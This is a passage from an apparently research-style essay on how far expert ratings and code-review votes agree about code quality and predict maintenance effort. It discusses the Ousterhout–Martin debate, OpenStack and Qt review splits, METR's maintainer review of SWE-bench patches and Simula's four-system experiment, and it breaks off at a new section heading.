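Ousterhout writes unit tests for all his work but thinks test-driven development (TDD) works against good design, because each cycle encourages the programmer to design only a tiny increment. Beck quotes this criticism in *Design in TDD* and disagrees with it. Martin answered that the problems Ousterhout feared do not occur in practice. In a reply quoted in a reader's comment on Beck's newsletter, Ousterhout admitted that he had no personal experience of TDD, but said that senior developers he trusted had complained of horrible code from teams that used it. Martin was relying on his own experience and Ousterhout on that of people he knew, and neither gave the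 other a way to check his evidence.

Part of this dispute may be about terminology. Someone replying to Ousterhout's announcement pointed out that the exchange had left out the first step in Beck's description of TDD, which takes place before any code is written. The new edition of *Clean Code* also lists "small bundles" as a testing discipline alongside TDD, and the name suggests something close to Ousterhout's habit of writing a larger piece of code and then its tests.

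Finished code rarely shows whether its author wrote the tests first. People who rate finished code therefore cannot directly express a view on TDD, and a model trained on their ratings would not learn one.

### Why the disagreement persists

The table separates the parts of the argument.

| | Common ground | What a study could test | What depends on the team and the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method length | Programs need dividing into parts | Which version newcomers can change faster and with fewer mistakes | Whether later requirements will use the parts separately |
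| Comments | Some code needs an explanation of its purpose | How much time comments save, and how often they become false | Whether readers already know the code, and whether the team will update comments |
| Tests | Unit tests are essential | Defects, time and later changes under each order of work | Whether developers stop to redesign between cycles |

There is little good evidence for the middle column. Martin concedes in his book that he can cite no research showing that very small functions are better, and the blogger Vivian Voss quotes this passage against him. Dubroy (2009), in *Are short methods actually worse?*, lists studies from 1984 to 1990 that favour longer routines, but programmers then used different languages and had no editors that could jump from a call to a definition. On TDD, Cross pointed to a 2009 Microsoft study that found fewer defects and 15% to 35% more development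 time. Ousterhout does not propose to test less, so a study would have to compare TDD with writing equally thorough tests afterwards to settle the argument with him.

In *one pile*, Beck calls Ousterhout a "lumper" and himself a "splitter", but guesses that over the life of a function, Ousterhout's functions and his own might differ little in length. Anyone with access to the history of both men's code could test this. If Beck is right, they disagree more about when to split a function than about how long it should end up.

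Better studies would still leave disagreements that arise because programmers work on different kinds of software. The programmer who defended hiding where the song library stores its data wrote that, where he works, somebody asks for a book or recipe library soon after the song library goes into use, and small parts are then ready for reuse. He accepted that Ousterhout's refusal to split the prime program did no harm, since anyone is unlikely to ask for a different kind of prime number. Someone who maintains numerical code and someone who maintains business software could both be right about their own work. arc42's definition of maintainability allows for this because it refers to the intended maintainers.

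Readers also need different things from code, and the same developer's needs may change within a day. The essay *Modularity. Details. Pick one* defends small methods as quicker to skim and easier to test. It also reports that programmers who dislike them most often complain to its author that they can't find things and have to click too much to see what is happening. Small methods suit a reader who wants the outline and trusts the names, but they hinder one who has to find a fault and can't trust anything yet.

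Five months of argument changed some details. Martin rewrote the program, and the new edition of *Clean Code* has sections on "entanglement" and "bouncing around", two common objections to small methods. But its chapter on functions still has a section headed "Small!". Both men understood the code and had heard the best case against their own position, so their remaining disagreement is not due to ignorance or carelessness. If they rated the two versions of the prime program again next year, each would very probably give the same answers. Their disagreement is a matter of taste rather than noise, even though each can give reasons for his view, so collecting more ratings would not remove it.

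Ousterhout and Martin both have books to defend, which gives them more reason than most people to hold their ground, so their exchange can't show how common such firm views are. The replies to Ousterhout's announcement can't show this either, because although they mostly favoured him, they came from a discussion group devoted to his book. Mokhova and colleagues' study offers better evidence. The engineers in it disagreed most about commenting and how to divide code into functions, the same two subjects Ousterhout and Martin disagree about.

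### Judgments of whole systems

All this evidence concerns small pieces of software. None of these studies had several architects independently rate the same design for a whole system, including its division into services, its data storage and the dependencies between its parts. There is little evidence on whether experts agree at that level, although such design decisions are among the most expensive to reverse.

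One likely reason is the amount of senior people's time required. Suppose two architects' ratings correlated at 0.3, about as well as two developers' ratings of short functions do. A panel would then need ten architects to reach a reliability of 0.8, by the Spearman–Brown formula. If each spent one day on each of 30 systems, the study would take 300 person-days, and a second round to separate taste from noise would double that.

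In a reply to a reader, American Scientist's *Software Engineering* describes the debate over designing a program before writing it as long and so far fruitless, and calls for less dogma until someone collects strong evidence. Agreement on small pieces of code would be a poor substitute for that evidence, because two architects could give every class in a system the same rating and still disagree about whether the system should be one program or several.

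## Code review: split votes, and merged patches reviewed again

In most of the studies so far, developers judged code because a researcher asked them to, but code review is part of their ordinary work. Before a project merges a patch (adds it to the program), other developers read it, comment on it and often vote. These reviewers know the rest of the program and will have to work with the result, so their votes are closer to the approval that AI companies want their models to win than ratings of short snippets are.

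### Votes on the same patch

*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) measured how often such votes conflict in four open-source projects. Nova and Neutron are parts of the cloud computing platform OpenStack, and QtBase and Qt Creator are parts of Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. Between 2011 and January 2018, these projects received 49,694 patches that more than one person reviewed.

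Both communities use a review tool called Gerrit, which offers five votes.

| Vote | Meaning | Who can cast it |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Approve for merging | Core team |
| +1 | Agree, but leave approval to others | Any reviewer |
| 0 | No position | Any reviewer |
| −1 | Disagree, but don't block | Any reviewer |
| −2 | Block merging | Core team |

OpenStack normally requires two +2 votes before a merge, and Qt requires one. Before anyone votes, automated checks hold back patches that don't compile or that break the project's style guides, which settles many formatting questions.

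Hirao and colleagues called a patch split if one reviewer voted for it and another voted against the same version. When a reviewer changed their vote, the researchers counted the first one. By this definition, reviewers split on 15% of patches in Qt Creator and 19% in QtBase, which are both Qt projects, and on 32% in Nova and 37% in Neutron, which are both OpenStack projects. Some of the difference between the two communities comes from OpenStack having more reviewers per patch, since each extra reviewer is another chance for a conflicting vote. Even patches without a split had about four reviewers in OpenStack, compared with just over two in Qt.

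Adding up the figures for the four projects shows what happened to the split patches.

| Opposing votes on one version | Patches | Later merged |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 7,326 | 71% |
| +2 and −1 | 5,230 | 87% |
| +1 and −2 | 611 | 33% |
| +2 and −2 | 466 | 59% |
| All split patches | 13,633 | 75% |

Authors often revise a patch after an objection, and the version that the project finally merges may satisfy everyone. A later merge therefore doesn't mean that the objectors were wrong or that their colleagues overruled them. Direct clashes between core members are rare in the table, where fewer than 1% of the patches with several reviewers received both a +2 and a −2.

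In an earlier study of the same two communities, *The Impact of a Low Level of Agreement Among Reviewers*, Hirao, Ihara and colleagues (2016) found that the outcome went against the majority for 15% of Qt patches and 31% of OpenStack patches. For example, OpenStack abandoned 467 patches that had two votes for and one against. More experienced reviewers' votes matched the outcome more often, but this is weak evidence of better judgment because senior reviewers help decide the outcome.

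The 2016 study also lists the number of patches with each combination of votes, which is enough to calculate a rough kappa for patches with exactly two votes.

| Patches with two votes | OpenStack | Qt |
|---|---|---|
| Both for | 6,533 | 11,995 |
| One for, one against | 4,941 | 2,046 |
| Both against | 2,407 | 521 |
| Raw agreement | 64% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.26 |

After correction for chance, agreement between reviewers (measured by kappa) is low in both Qt and OpenStack, and nearly the same. Qt's raw agreement is much higher, mainly because 89% of its votes were positive, compared with 65% in OpenStack. The counts seem to combine votes on successive versions of a patch, so in some of the apparent conflicts, one reviewer may have objected to a draft and another approved the improved version. Those cases would make kappa too low.

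### What the reviewers disagreed about

Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues read the discussions of 1,240 patches from Nova and QtBase to find out why votes conflicted. They covered all 305 patches with both a +2 and a −2, 630 randomly chosen patches with both a +1 and a −1, and 305 randomly chosen patches without a split vote. At least two of the researchers labelled each discussion and talked through any differences.

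The researchers found no real disagreement in 407 of the 630 weak splits (65%). Usually the reviewer who voted −1 had noticed a problem that the reviewers who voted +1 had missed, and the others then waited for a new version. If the samples are typical, leaving these cases out would lower the share of split patches from 32% to about 20% in Nova and from 19% to about 13% in QtBase. The true figures may be lower still, since the researchers didn't check the many splits between +2 and −1. All but 12 of the roughly 300 strong splits were real disagreements.

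If one reviewer overlooks a problem that another catches, and trainers use every vote as a label, the training data will still show the same code once as good and once as bad. Pointing out the problem would probably settle most of these conflicts, as with the oversights in the infrastructure scripts.

Many of the real disagreements had little to do with the code. The next table shows the main concern in patches that their authors or reviewers eventually abandoned, with Nova and QtBase combined.

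| Main concern | +2 and −2 | +1 and −1 | No split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something outside the patch | 55% | 29% | 44% |
| The content of the patch | 45% | 71% | 52% |
| None, since the author only wanted early feedback | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The most common outside concern was that the project didn't need the patch, often because another one had already fixed the problem. In Nova's strong splits, timing was about as common a concern. Core members there cast a "procedural −2" to keep new work out while the project prepares a release, then withdraw it afterwards. Of the roughly 134 Nova patches merged despite a +2 and a −2, 77 had been held back this way. Neither vote on these patches was wrong, since the +2 meant that the code was good enough and the −2 meant that it had come at the wrong time.

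Timing also helps explain why the order of votes seems to matter. Across the four projects, 43% to 58% of strongly split patches were eventually merged if the +2 came first, compared with 75% to 94% if the −2 came first. In Nova, however, 30 of the 49 merged patches where the −2 came first had been held up by the release schedule. Those patches only had to wait, so their merging doesn't show that a late supporter can rescue a patch.

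Other disputes were about scope. In QtBase, one core reviewer approved a patch and another blocked it because it covered too little. They argued for five days without agreeing. A month later the patch's author, who hadn't taken part in the argument, abandoned it and never submitted another patch to that project. In a different Qt review, a reviewer suspected that the same fix was needed in more places, but withdrew the objection after a colleague explained why it wasn't. The reviewers in the first dispute seem to have wanted different things from the patch, whereas the reviewer in the second was missing a fact about the program.

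When reviewers disagreed about content, it was usually about design, for instance whether a different solution would be better. Readability shares a category with bugs and broken compatibility, and that whole category came up only 22 times in the roughly 244 abandoned patches with a real split. So readability, which students and professionals rated in the snippet studies, seldom decides what happens to a patch here, perhaps because automated checks and earlier revisions have removed the worst cases. Design is the deciding factor much more often, but there is the least evidence on whether experts agree about it.

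This limits how useful merge records are as a training target. A model trained to treat merged patches as good code and abandoned ones as bad would be learning partly from outcomes decided by release schedules and duplicated work. Even without a split vote, 44% of abandoned patches failed for reasons outside the patch. Trainers would have to read the discussions, as Hirao and colleagues did, to separate these from patches that reviewers rejected for their design.

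### Votes that follow other votes

Gerrit shows reviewers all earlier comments and votes on a patch, so their votes are not independent judgments. In *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, Thongtanunam and Hassan analysed 83,750 OpenStack and Qt patches. Reviewers were more likely to vote for a patch if a larger share of earlier votes were positive, if there were fewer earlier comments, or if they had reviewed more of the author's past work. Together, visible information of this kind was more strongly associated with the vote than the measured properties of the patch, such as the number of added lines. One OpenStack reviewer gave a colleague's +1 as a reason for casting a +2.

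But reviewers would also vote alike if they independently recognised a good patch. Line counts and similar measurements don't capture quality well enough to rule this out. An experiment can do so more reliably. *Primers or Reminders* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) reports one with 85 developers, most of whom had at least three years' professional experience. Only some of them saw an existing comment about a bug before reviewing the code. The comment made no detectable difference for three of the four bugs they were looking for. For the fourth, a type that reviewers don't usually check for, the comment helped them find a second example. These results are reassuring about bugs, but the experiment didn't test whether developers copy each other's verdicts on whether code is good enough to merge.

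Copying other reviewers' votes would make agreement look higher than it is. The effect of silence is harder to predict, because the missing votes could have gone either way. Under a custom known as lazy consensus, reviewers stay out of a discussion once someone else has raised a concern. Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues suggest this custom as one reason why positive votes came before negative ones in 70% of split patches.

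Reviewers' roles also influence their votes. Of the 20 most active reviewers in the four projects, 16 more often blocked patches that others had supported than approved patches that others had opposed. The other four never blocked a patch that someone had already approved. They were senior members with managerial roles who seemed to join reviews late to push through high-priority work. A +2 in the training data could therefore reflect either the reviewer's opinion of the code or the need to merge it quickly.

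### Merged patches under a second review

A cleaner test would have maintainers, the developers with authority to merge patches, judge finished work without seeing anyone else's vote. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, came close to this in March 2026 with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. Its main purpose was to find out whether AI-written patches that pass automated tests would satisfy maintainers. To interpret the results, the researchers needed to know how maintainers would treat human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

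METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human ones, all from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks graded by tests. The human patches were a random half of the original patches for the 95 tasks from these projects. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR didn't tell them which ones, or that the projects had merged them. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge, from 0% to 100%.

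They accepted 68% of the human patches, which is 32 of 47. With so few patches, the uncertainty is considerable:

0.68 ± 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) ≈ 0.68 ± 0.13

The acceptance rate over many such patches could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. This range accounts only for chance in which patches were sampled. It doesn't account for differences between maintainers, and four others might have been stricter or more lenient.

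The progress ratings make the rejections look less severe. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to acceptance, and they rated 40 of them (around 85%) at least 80% of the way. They accepted only 32, so they considered at least eight of the 15 patches they sent back nearly ready. Requesting changes is an ordinary step in review, much like a −1 on Gerrit, and the developer would normally fix a few details and resubmit such a patch. METR concludes that maintainers' subjective judgment plays a part in the final steps to acceptance.

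Inconsistent judgment is one possible reason why a maintainer would send back a patch that the project had once merged, but several features of the second review could also have changed the result.

| Feature of the second review | Likely effect on acceptance |
|---|---|
| A different person may have reviewed the patch | Lower, if the first reviewer's taste helped it through |
| The project's standards may have changed since the merge | Lower, if they have become stricter |
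| No automated tests or style checks were running | Lower, if the maintainer could not confirm that a change was safe |
| The code and the reported problem were old | Unclear |
| METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests | Higher |
| A maintainer might recognise a patch the project had merged | Higher |

METR reduced the problem of missing checks by telling the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. But it didn't have two people review the same patch, or one person review it twice. The two scikit-learn maintainers could have reviewed the same patches, but METR divided the patches between them at random. The results therefore can't distinguish a difference in taste from noise or from a change in the project's rules. Written criteria, which some newer benchmarks take from maintainers, would leave fewer possible explanations.

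The 68% is also not a measure of agreement, because it has no counterpart for human patches that the projects turned down. Suppose that the original reviewers and METR's maintainers would each accept a share p of all patches that people submit. Then the kappa between them is

κ = (0.68 − p) / (1 − p)

If the maintainers would accept 50% of all human patches, merged or not, kappa is 0.36. If they would accept 60%, kappa is 0.2, about the same as the value calculated from the OpenStack and Qt votes. If they would accept 68%, kappa is zero, and the original decision doesn't help predict the new one. Adding a few dozen rejected human patches to the study would have shown which of these rates is closest to the truth.

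### Correcting for the rejected human patches

METR used the 68% as a yardstick for AI-written patches. If maintainers reject about a third of the patches that real projects merged, it would be unfair to expect them to accept every good patch from a model. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

corrected score = acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its corrected score is 50%, because they accepted its patches half as often as the merged human patches. The correction doesn't change the automated test scores, because the human patches all pass those tests.

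As a comparison with human patches, the division needs no further defence. Reading the 50% as the share of tasks for which the model wrote a good patch requires stronger assumptions. Say that a share g of the patches are good, that maintainers accept good ones 68% of the time, and that they accept bad ones at a rate b. Then

acceptance rate = 0.68 g + b (1 − g), so g = (acceptance rate − b) / (0.68 − b)

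METR's formula assumes that b is zero, meaning that maintainers sometimes reject good patches by mistake but never accept bad ones. The same 34% leads to different results under other assumptions.

| Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Share of good patches implied by 34% |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0% | 50% |
| 68% | 10% | 41% |
| 55% | 0% | 62% |
| 81% | 0% | 42% |

The last two rows use the ends of the plausible range for the human baseline. METR acknowledges that its published error margins don't include uncertainty about this baseline.

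The correction also assumes that a good AI-written patch would be rejected as often as a good human one. The human patches had already been reviewed and often revised, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR says it therefore isn't comparing AI with people on equal terms, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults.

Maintainers may also have guessed which patches came from AI and which from people. AI-written code often has a recognisable style, and some maintainers hold that against it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined patches that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. Most had no reason attached, and the reasons given ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". Developers in general may be less hostile. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries,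 found that AI authorship alone wasn't a reason to refuse a patch. Respondents cared more about whether a person had checked the change, could explain it and would maintain it after it was merged. METR's maintainers had no such person to ask about either the AI or the human patches. If they recognised some human patches and trusted them more, the 68% is too high as a baseline for anonymous work, and the corrected scores for AI are too low.

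### The gap between tests and maintainers

METR tested patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the rate at which maintainers accepted their patches, or 24.2 points higher after the correction. The approximate averages can be calculated from these two gaps.

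| Average over five models | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Relative to human patches | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. The gap would remain under other baselines, shrinking to about 16 points if the true human acceptance rate were 55% and growing to about 30 if it were 81%. Even when METR used a more lenient standard, counting every patch that maintainers put at least 80% of the way to acceptance, test scores were 23.8 points higher before any correction.

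Only part of this gap is about code quality in the sense of style and structure. Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and some patches passed the tests but were rejected because they didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. The mix of failures varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests but more that maintainers rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. The four maintainers' opinions were consistent enough to show differences between models, even though they sent back a third of the merged human patches.

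The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest's larger gap could reflect higher standards, tests that miss more, or a single strict maintainer, since only one person reviewed its patches. A company that buys reviews to train a model would want the model to learn a project's standards but not one reviewer's severity, and it can't tell them apart with one reviewer per project.

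METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches covering 27 tasks and found only one task where valid work had failed the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more reason to doubt the assumption. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those audited. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Maintainers might well accept some of these patches, which would make the real gap smaller. However, the audited tasks were unusually troublesome, and METR's results barely changed when it adjusted for the error rate in its own check.

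The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and METR's *Notes* up to 16 November 2026 include no repeat of the study with later models. METR estimated that test scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, but this estimate is too uncertain to show how later models would do. It fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that were the best available when released.

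The leading system now passes the tests on nearly all of these tasks, so repeating the study on the same benchmark would measure almost only maintainers' judgment. But OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. A model that had memorised the merged patches could match the human baseline without learning what maintainers want. A new study would need patches for problems that arose after the models' training data ended, and at least two maintainers to review each patch.

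## Whether expert ratings predict how hard code is to work with

Reviewers could agree about every patch and still be wrong about which ones will cause trouble later. Most of the studies so far compare opinions with other opinions. Researchers can instead test a maintainability rating by having developers change the code and recording how long they take and how many faults they introduce. Buse and Weimer did an indirect check when they linked readability scores to warnings from a bug-finding tool, but the most direct check comes from Norway.

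### Four versions of one system

Simula Research Laboratory, a Norwegian research institute, hired four consultancies to build a web application for tracking its empirical studies. They worked independently from the same specification and delivered four Java systems that did the same things, known as A, B, C and D. The prices ranged from €18,000 to €61,000, and the largest system had about three times as many lines of code as the smallest.

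In *Assessing Software System Maintainability Using Structural Measures and Expert Assessments*, Anda (2007) compared two ways of predicting how easy software systems would be to maintain. One used structural measures, such as class size and how much classes depended on each other. The other used the opinions of two Java consultants, one with more than twenty years' experience and one with ten, who examined the code separately and chose their own criteria.

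A companion paper, Anda's *Assessment of Software System Evolvability*, lists 11 characteristics that the consultants considered, including naming, comments, simplicity and whether the design suited a system of this size. They found system A satisfactory on all 11, D on eight, B on about two and C on one. The two consultants had very similar criteria and conclusions, although they had not communicated, but they disagreed about which system was worst. One gave more weight to size and simplicity and put B last, while the other emphasized object-oriented principles (rules for dividing a program into classes) and put C last.

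Two years after the systems went into use, Simula replaced the platform they ran on, so all four needed changes. It hired six developers from companies in the Czech Republic and Poland, choosing them from a pool of 65 partly for their results in a programming study. Each developer connected a system to a new data source, replaced its login and added customisable reports, then repeated the work on a second system.

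*Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability* (Yamashita and Counsell, 2012) compared the forecasts with the hours the developers spent and the faults they introduced. It used only each developer's first system, because the second took about half as long. The last column of the table is calculated from the rankings, and the line counts come from a later analysis of the same project.

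| | Easiest to hardest | Pairs of systems in the same order as the result |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant who stressed simplicity | A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 |
| Consultant who stressed object-oriented principles | A, D, B, C | 2 of 6 |
| Structural measures | D, A, B, C | 3 of 6 |
| Number of code smells | C, D, A, B | 6 of 6 |
| Total lines of code | C, D, A, B | 6 of 6 |
| Measured hours and faults | C, D, A, B | – |

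The consultants agreed with each other on five of the six pairs. They matched the measured result on only two or three, and guessing would get three right on average.

System C caused most of the errors. It had no inheritance and kept much of its logic in one large class, which the developers found prone to faults. One of them called the system messy but easy to learn. The two developers who started with C needed 54 and 64 hours, compared with 57 and 110 hours for the two who started with A. The consultants had found nothing unsatisfactory in A, but the developers who changed it complained about duplicated code and classes that did jobs unrelated to their purpose.

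The consultants' written report fits the results better than their rankings do. They wrote that small changes to C might be easy but a significant extension was unrealistic, and that D might be a better choice than A for a large extension. Simula's changes were small to medium, so C's good result is consistent with the report. Yamashita and Counsell call expert judgment the most accurate and flexible of the methods, largely because it can take account of conditions such as the size of a change, although the number of code smells matched the result more closely in their own comparison. Rankings omit these conditions, as do reward models trained on single scores or choices.

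### What four systems can show

Four systems can be ranked in only 24 ways, and a random ranking would put at least five of the six pairs in the right order one time in six. So neither the consultants' agreement nor the success of the line count is strong evidence by itself. B and D each had only one developer in the first round, and the large gap between the two developers on A shows how much a single result can depend on the developer.

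The order also changes with the method of analysis. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (2012), Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues used both rounds, counted only the time that a plug-in recorded on each file, and adjusted for the round. C took 17 hours, A 24, D 28 and B 39, so C was still the easiest system and B the hardest. Compared with this order, the consultants got four and three pairs right instead of three and two.

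Size was the most consistent predictor. *Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) compared common quality measures with the developers' effort on the four systems. The measures were inconsistent with each other, and only size and low cohesion (classes whose parts have little to do with each other) were strongly associated with more effort.

Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues then tested 12 code smells, including feature envy, in individual files. After they adjusted for file size and the number of revisions, none of the smells was associated with more time. Their model explained 58% of the variation in effort with or without the smells. Poor design may force developers to make more revisions, so adjusting for revisions could hide some of the harm. But when they adjusted for size and not revisions, only feature envy had an association, which was weak and could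 easily be due to chance, given that they tested 12 smells.

C and D had similar total line counts, but C's files were twice as long on average, and developers still changed C faster. The experts who rated single Java classes for maintainability tended to give long ones lower ratings, so a reward model trained on their ratings would probably have scored D's files higher. Judgments of individual files therefore may not add up to a correct judgment of the whole system. With only two systems, which also differed in many other ways, we can't conclude that long files are better.

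### Claiming to understand code and understanding it

Outcomes are easier to measure with short code. For *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, 50 students and 13 professional developers read Java methods from a set of 50. They said whether they understood each method and then answered three questions about it. Scalabrino and colleagues compared the results with 121 measures, including size, complexity and readability, and concluded that none captured how understandable the code was.

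*Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) reports that participants claimed to understand the method in 304 of 440 cases (69%). It also reports how many questions they answered correctly in those cases.

| Correct answers after claiming to understand | Cases | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 77 | 25% |
| Two | 138 | 45% |
| One or none | 89 | 29% |

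Participants' claims to understand the code thus did not reliably show that they understood it completely, even though they had just read it. Some wrong answers were probably slips, and three questions test only part of what a method does. But someone who rates code as clear after a quick reading may have missed the same details as these participants, and a panel of such raters could agree that a misleading method is clear.

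Attempts to predict measured understanding from code have had mixed results. De Silva and colleagues trained models to predict which of two snippets people would find easier, rather than a score for each. These models improved on simple guessing by up to 138% on average, while models that predicted scores improved on it by at most 33%. The two tasks have different baselines, so the percentages don't show how often either kind of model was right. Also, 12,100 of the roughly 12,500 human measurements were Buse and Weimer's readability ratings, which are opinions rather than tests of understanding.

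Additional information about the code has not helped much in predicting how hard it is to understand. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) added warnings from verifiers, tools that try to prove properties of a program, and found no benefit. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated an earlier experiment with the same code but different students, and did not confirm the links the original had suggested between code measurements and understanding.

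The study by Arvan and colleagues is more favourable to experts. Of 14 measures taken from students, the time they needed to answer questions about what the code does with particular inputs best matched the engineers' final ranking. The students' own ratings matched it less well. Experts' judgments of difficulty can therefore match other people's performance, at least for eight short methods. The engineers reached their ranking over three rounds rather than from a first impression. They summarised what each method did, ranked the methods, read one another's anonymous comments and revised their rankings.

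### A number on the screen

Sharing information with raters can also mislead them. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) tested whether a displayed quality score acts as an anchor, a starting value that pulls people's estimates towards it. Their participants were master's students in software engineering who said they knew Java well. Each student read three Java methods in what looked like an ordinary code editor and worked out what each method would return for five inputs. The researchers warned the students that the methods might contain bugs, so they could not simply trust the documentation.

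The students saw the code next to an invented score for how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). One randomly chosen group saw a score that suggested the code was easy, and the other saw one that suggested it was hard, although both groups saw the same methods. After finishing each method, the students rated its difficulty on the same scale.

The invented score had a large effect on the students' ratings but no apparent effect on how long they took or how many answers they got right. It changed their ratings even though they had just experienced the code's difficulty by working through it. Professionals may be susceptible too. In a similar experiment with 50 professionals and 206 students, reported in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022), a hint in the instructions about the code's difficulty was enough to shift the ratings.

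An anchor that all raters share can make them agree more while making them less accurate. Suppose that ratings vary for these reasons:

rating = actual difficulty + anchor + taste + noise

Suppose that, without an anchor, actual difficulty accounts for 30 units of variance in the ratings, and taste and noise together account for 70. Two raters' scores then correlate at 30/100 = 0.30. If all raters see the same anchor score for each piece of code, unrelated to its difficulty, and this adds another 30 units of variance, they share those units too, so the correlation rises to 60/130 ≈ 0.46.

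| | No anchor | Shared, irrelevant anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Reliability of a panel of ten | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of the panel's average with actual difficulty | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Adding raters would not fix this. Averaging reduces the effect of individual taste and noise, but it doesn't remove the influence of a score that every rater has seen. Even a huge panel's average would correlate with actual difficulty at only √(30/60) ≈ 0.71. A company that looked only at agreement would conclude that the anchored ratings were better training data.

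The effect of anchoring depends on the scores raters see. If the scores measured difficulty well, they could improve both agreement and accuracy. If every piece of code had the same score, all the ratings might shift but keep their order, which would matter mainly for decisions to accept or reject code. If raters saw different scores for the same code, as Wyrich and colleagues' two groups did, they would agree less.

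Outside experiments, a shared anchor could be a code checker's score, a colleague's earlier vote or a rule that most developers learned in training. Such an anchor may be one reason why Simula's consultants, who never spoke to each other, both ranked C well below A. Anda notes that experts may see unfamiliar designs as problematic. Agreement between experts can't show whether a rule they share reflects experience of what makes code hard to change or only similar training.

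### Outcomes as a training target

Trainers could avoid some of these problems by rewarding code based on how people perform when they work on it. They could measure the time a developer needs to make a later change, the faults that the change introduces, and how well someone new to the code can answer questions about it. In Wyrich and colleagues' experiment, the anchor that moved the ratings apparently did not affect time or correctness.

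Cost is the main obstacle. Simula paid about €50,000 for the six developers, who completed the changes on 11 developer–system combinations in three to four weeks, or roughly €4,500 for each combination. This doesn't include the €156,000 for writing the four systems. A reliable comparison would need many more people. Suppose that developers' times on the same system have a standard deviation of 30% of the average, which is about what the pairs of first-round results for A and C suggest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between two versions, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a study would need this many developers for each version:

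n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 / 0.20)² ≈ 35

One comparison with 70 developers at Simula's prices would cost about €320,000. The engineers in Mokhova and colleagues' pilot compared two programs in 40 seconds.

Smaller tasks are cheaper, but the time people take on them can vary too widely to be useful. In the data on Scalabrino and colleagues' 50 methods, recorded times ranged from 3 to 1,649 seconds, and De Silva and colleagues left time out of their predictions because it varied so much with the person and the task. Researchers also learn little from short tasks about whether a design will survive years of changes. Faults are another possible measure, but they can be too rare. Simula's acceptance tests found so few that Sjøberg and colleagues could not use them to compare files.

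Evidence of how hard code is to maintain takes the longest to collect. Simula's systems had been running for two years before they needed major changes. The project covered only the first round of major changes, so Sjøberg and colleagues could not rule out that code smells do harm only after several rounds. A company that trains a new model every few months would train several more before it had such results.

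Estimating effort from version histories takes less work than timing developers, because the histories already record which code was changed later. In the Simula project, the time spent on an existing file had a correlation of 0.59 with the number of lines changed and 0.47 with the number of revisions. *Revisiting the debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) used later changes as a stand-in for effort across several hundred thousand Java methods, and found that the usefulness of code measurements depended on the context and the size of the method. However, developers also change code often because it is useful or because requirements change, so a model rewarded for code that stays unchanged might learn to write useless code.

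Trainers could also use a model to simulate human readers. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) tested Centaur, a language model built to predict human behaviour. Across nine datasets, Centaur predicted what people did in comprehension tasks better than Llama 3.1, the model it was built from. Another option is to have a coding model make the later change and measure its effort, for a small fraction of what Simula spent, but code that is easy for a model to change may not be easy for a person to change.

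Using outcomes would also require judgment, because someone has to choose which changes to test, who will make them and how many hours a fault is worth. Simula's small changes favoured C, but D might have done better on a large extension. Because trainers can afford so few measurements, they might do better to use outcomes to check ratings than to replace them. They could have experts rate a few dozen programs on several questions, pay developers to make the same kinds of changes to each program, and keep the questions whose answers predicted how long the changes took and how many faults resulted.

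## Developers choosing between two AI answers, and AI judges predicting the choice

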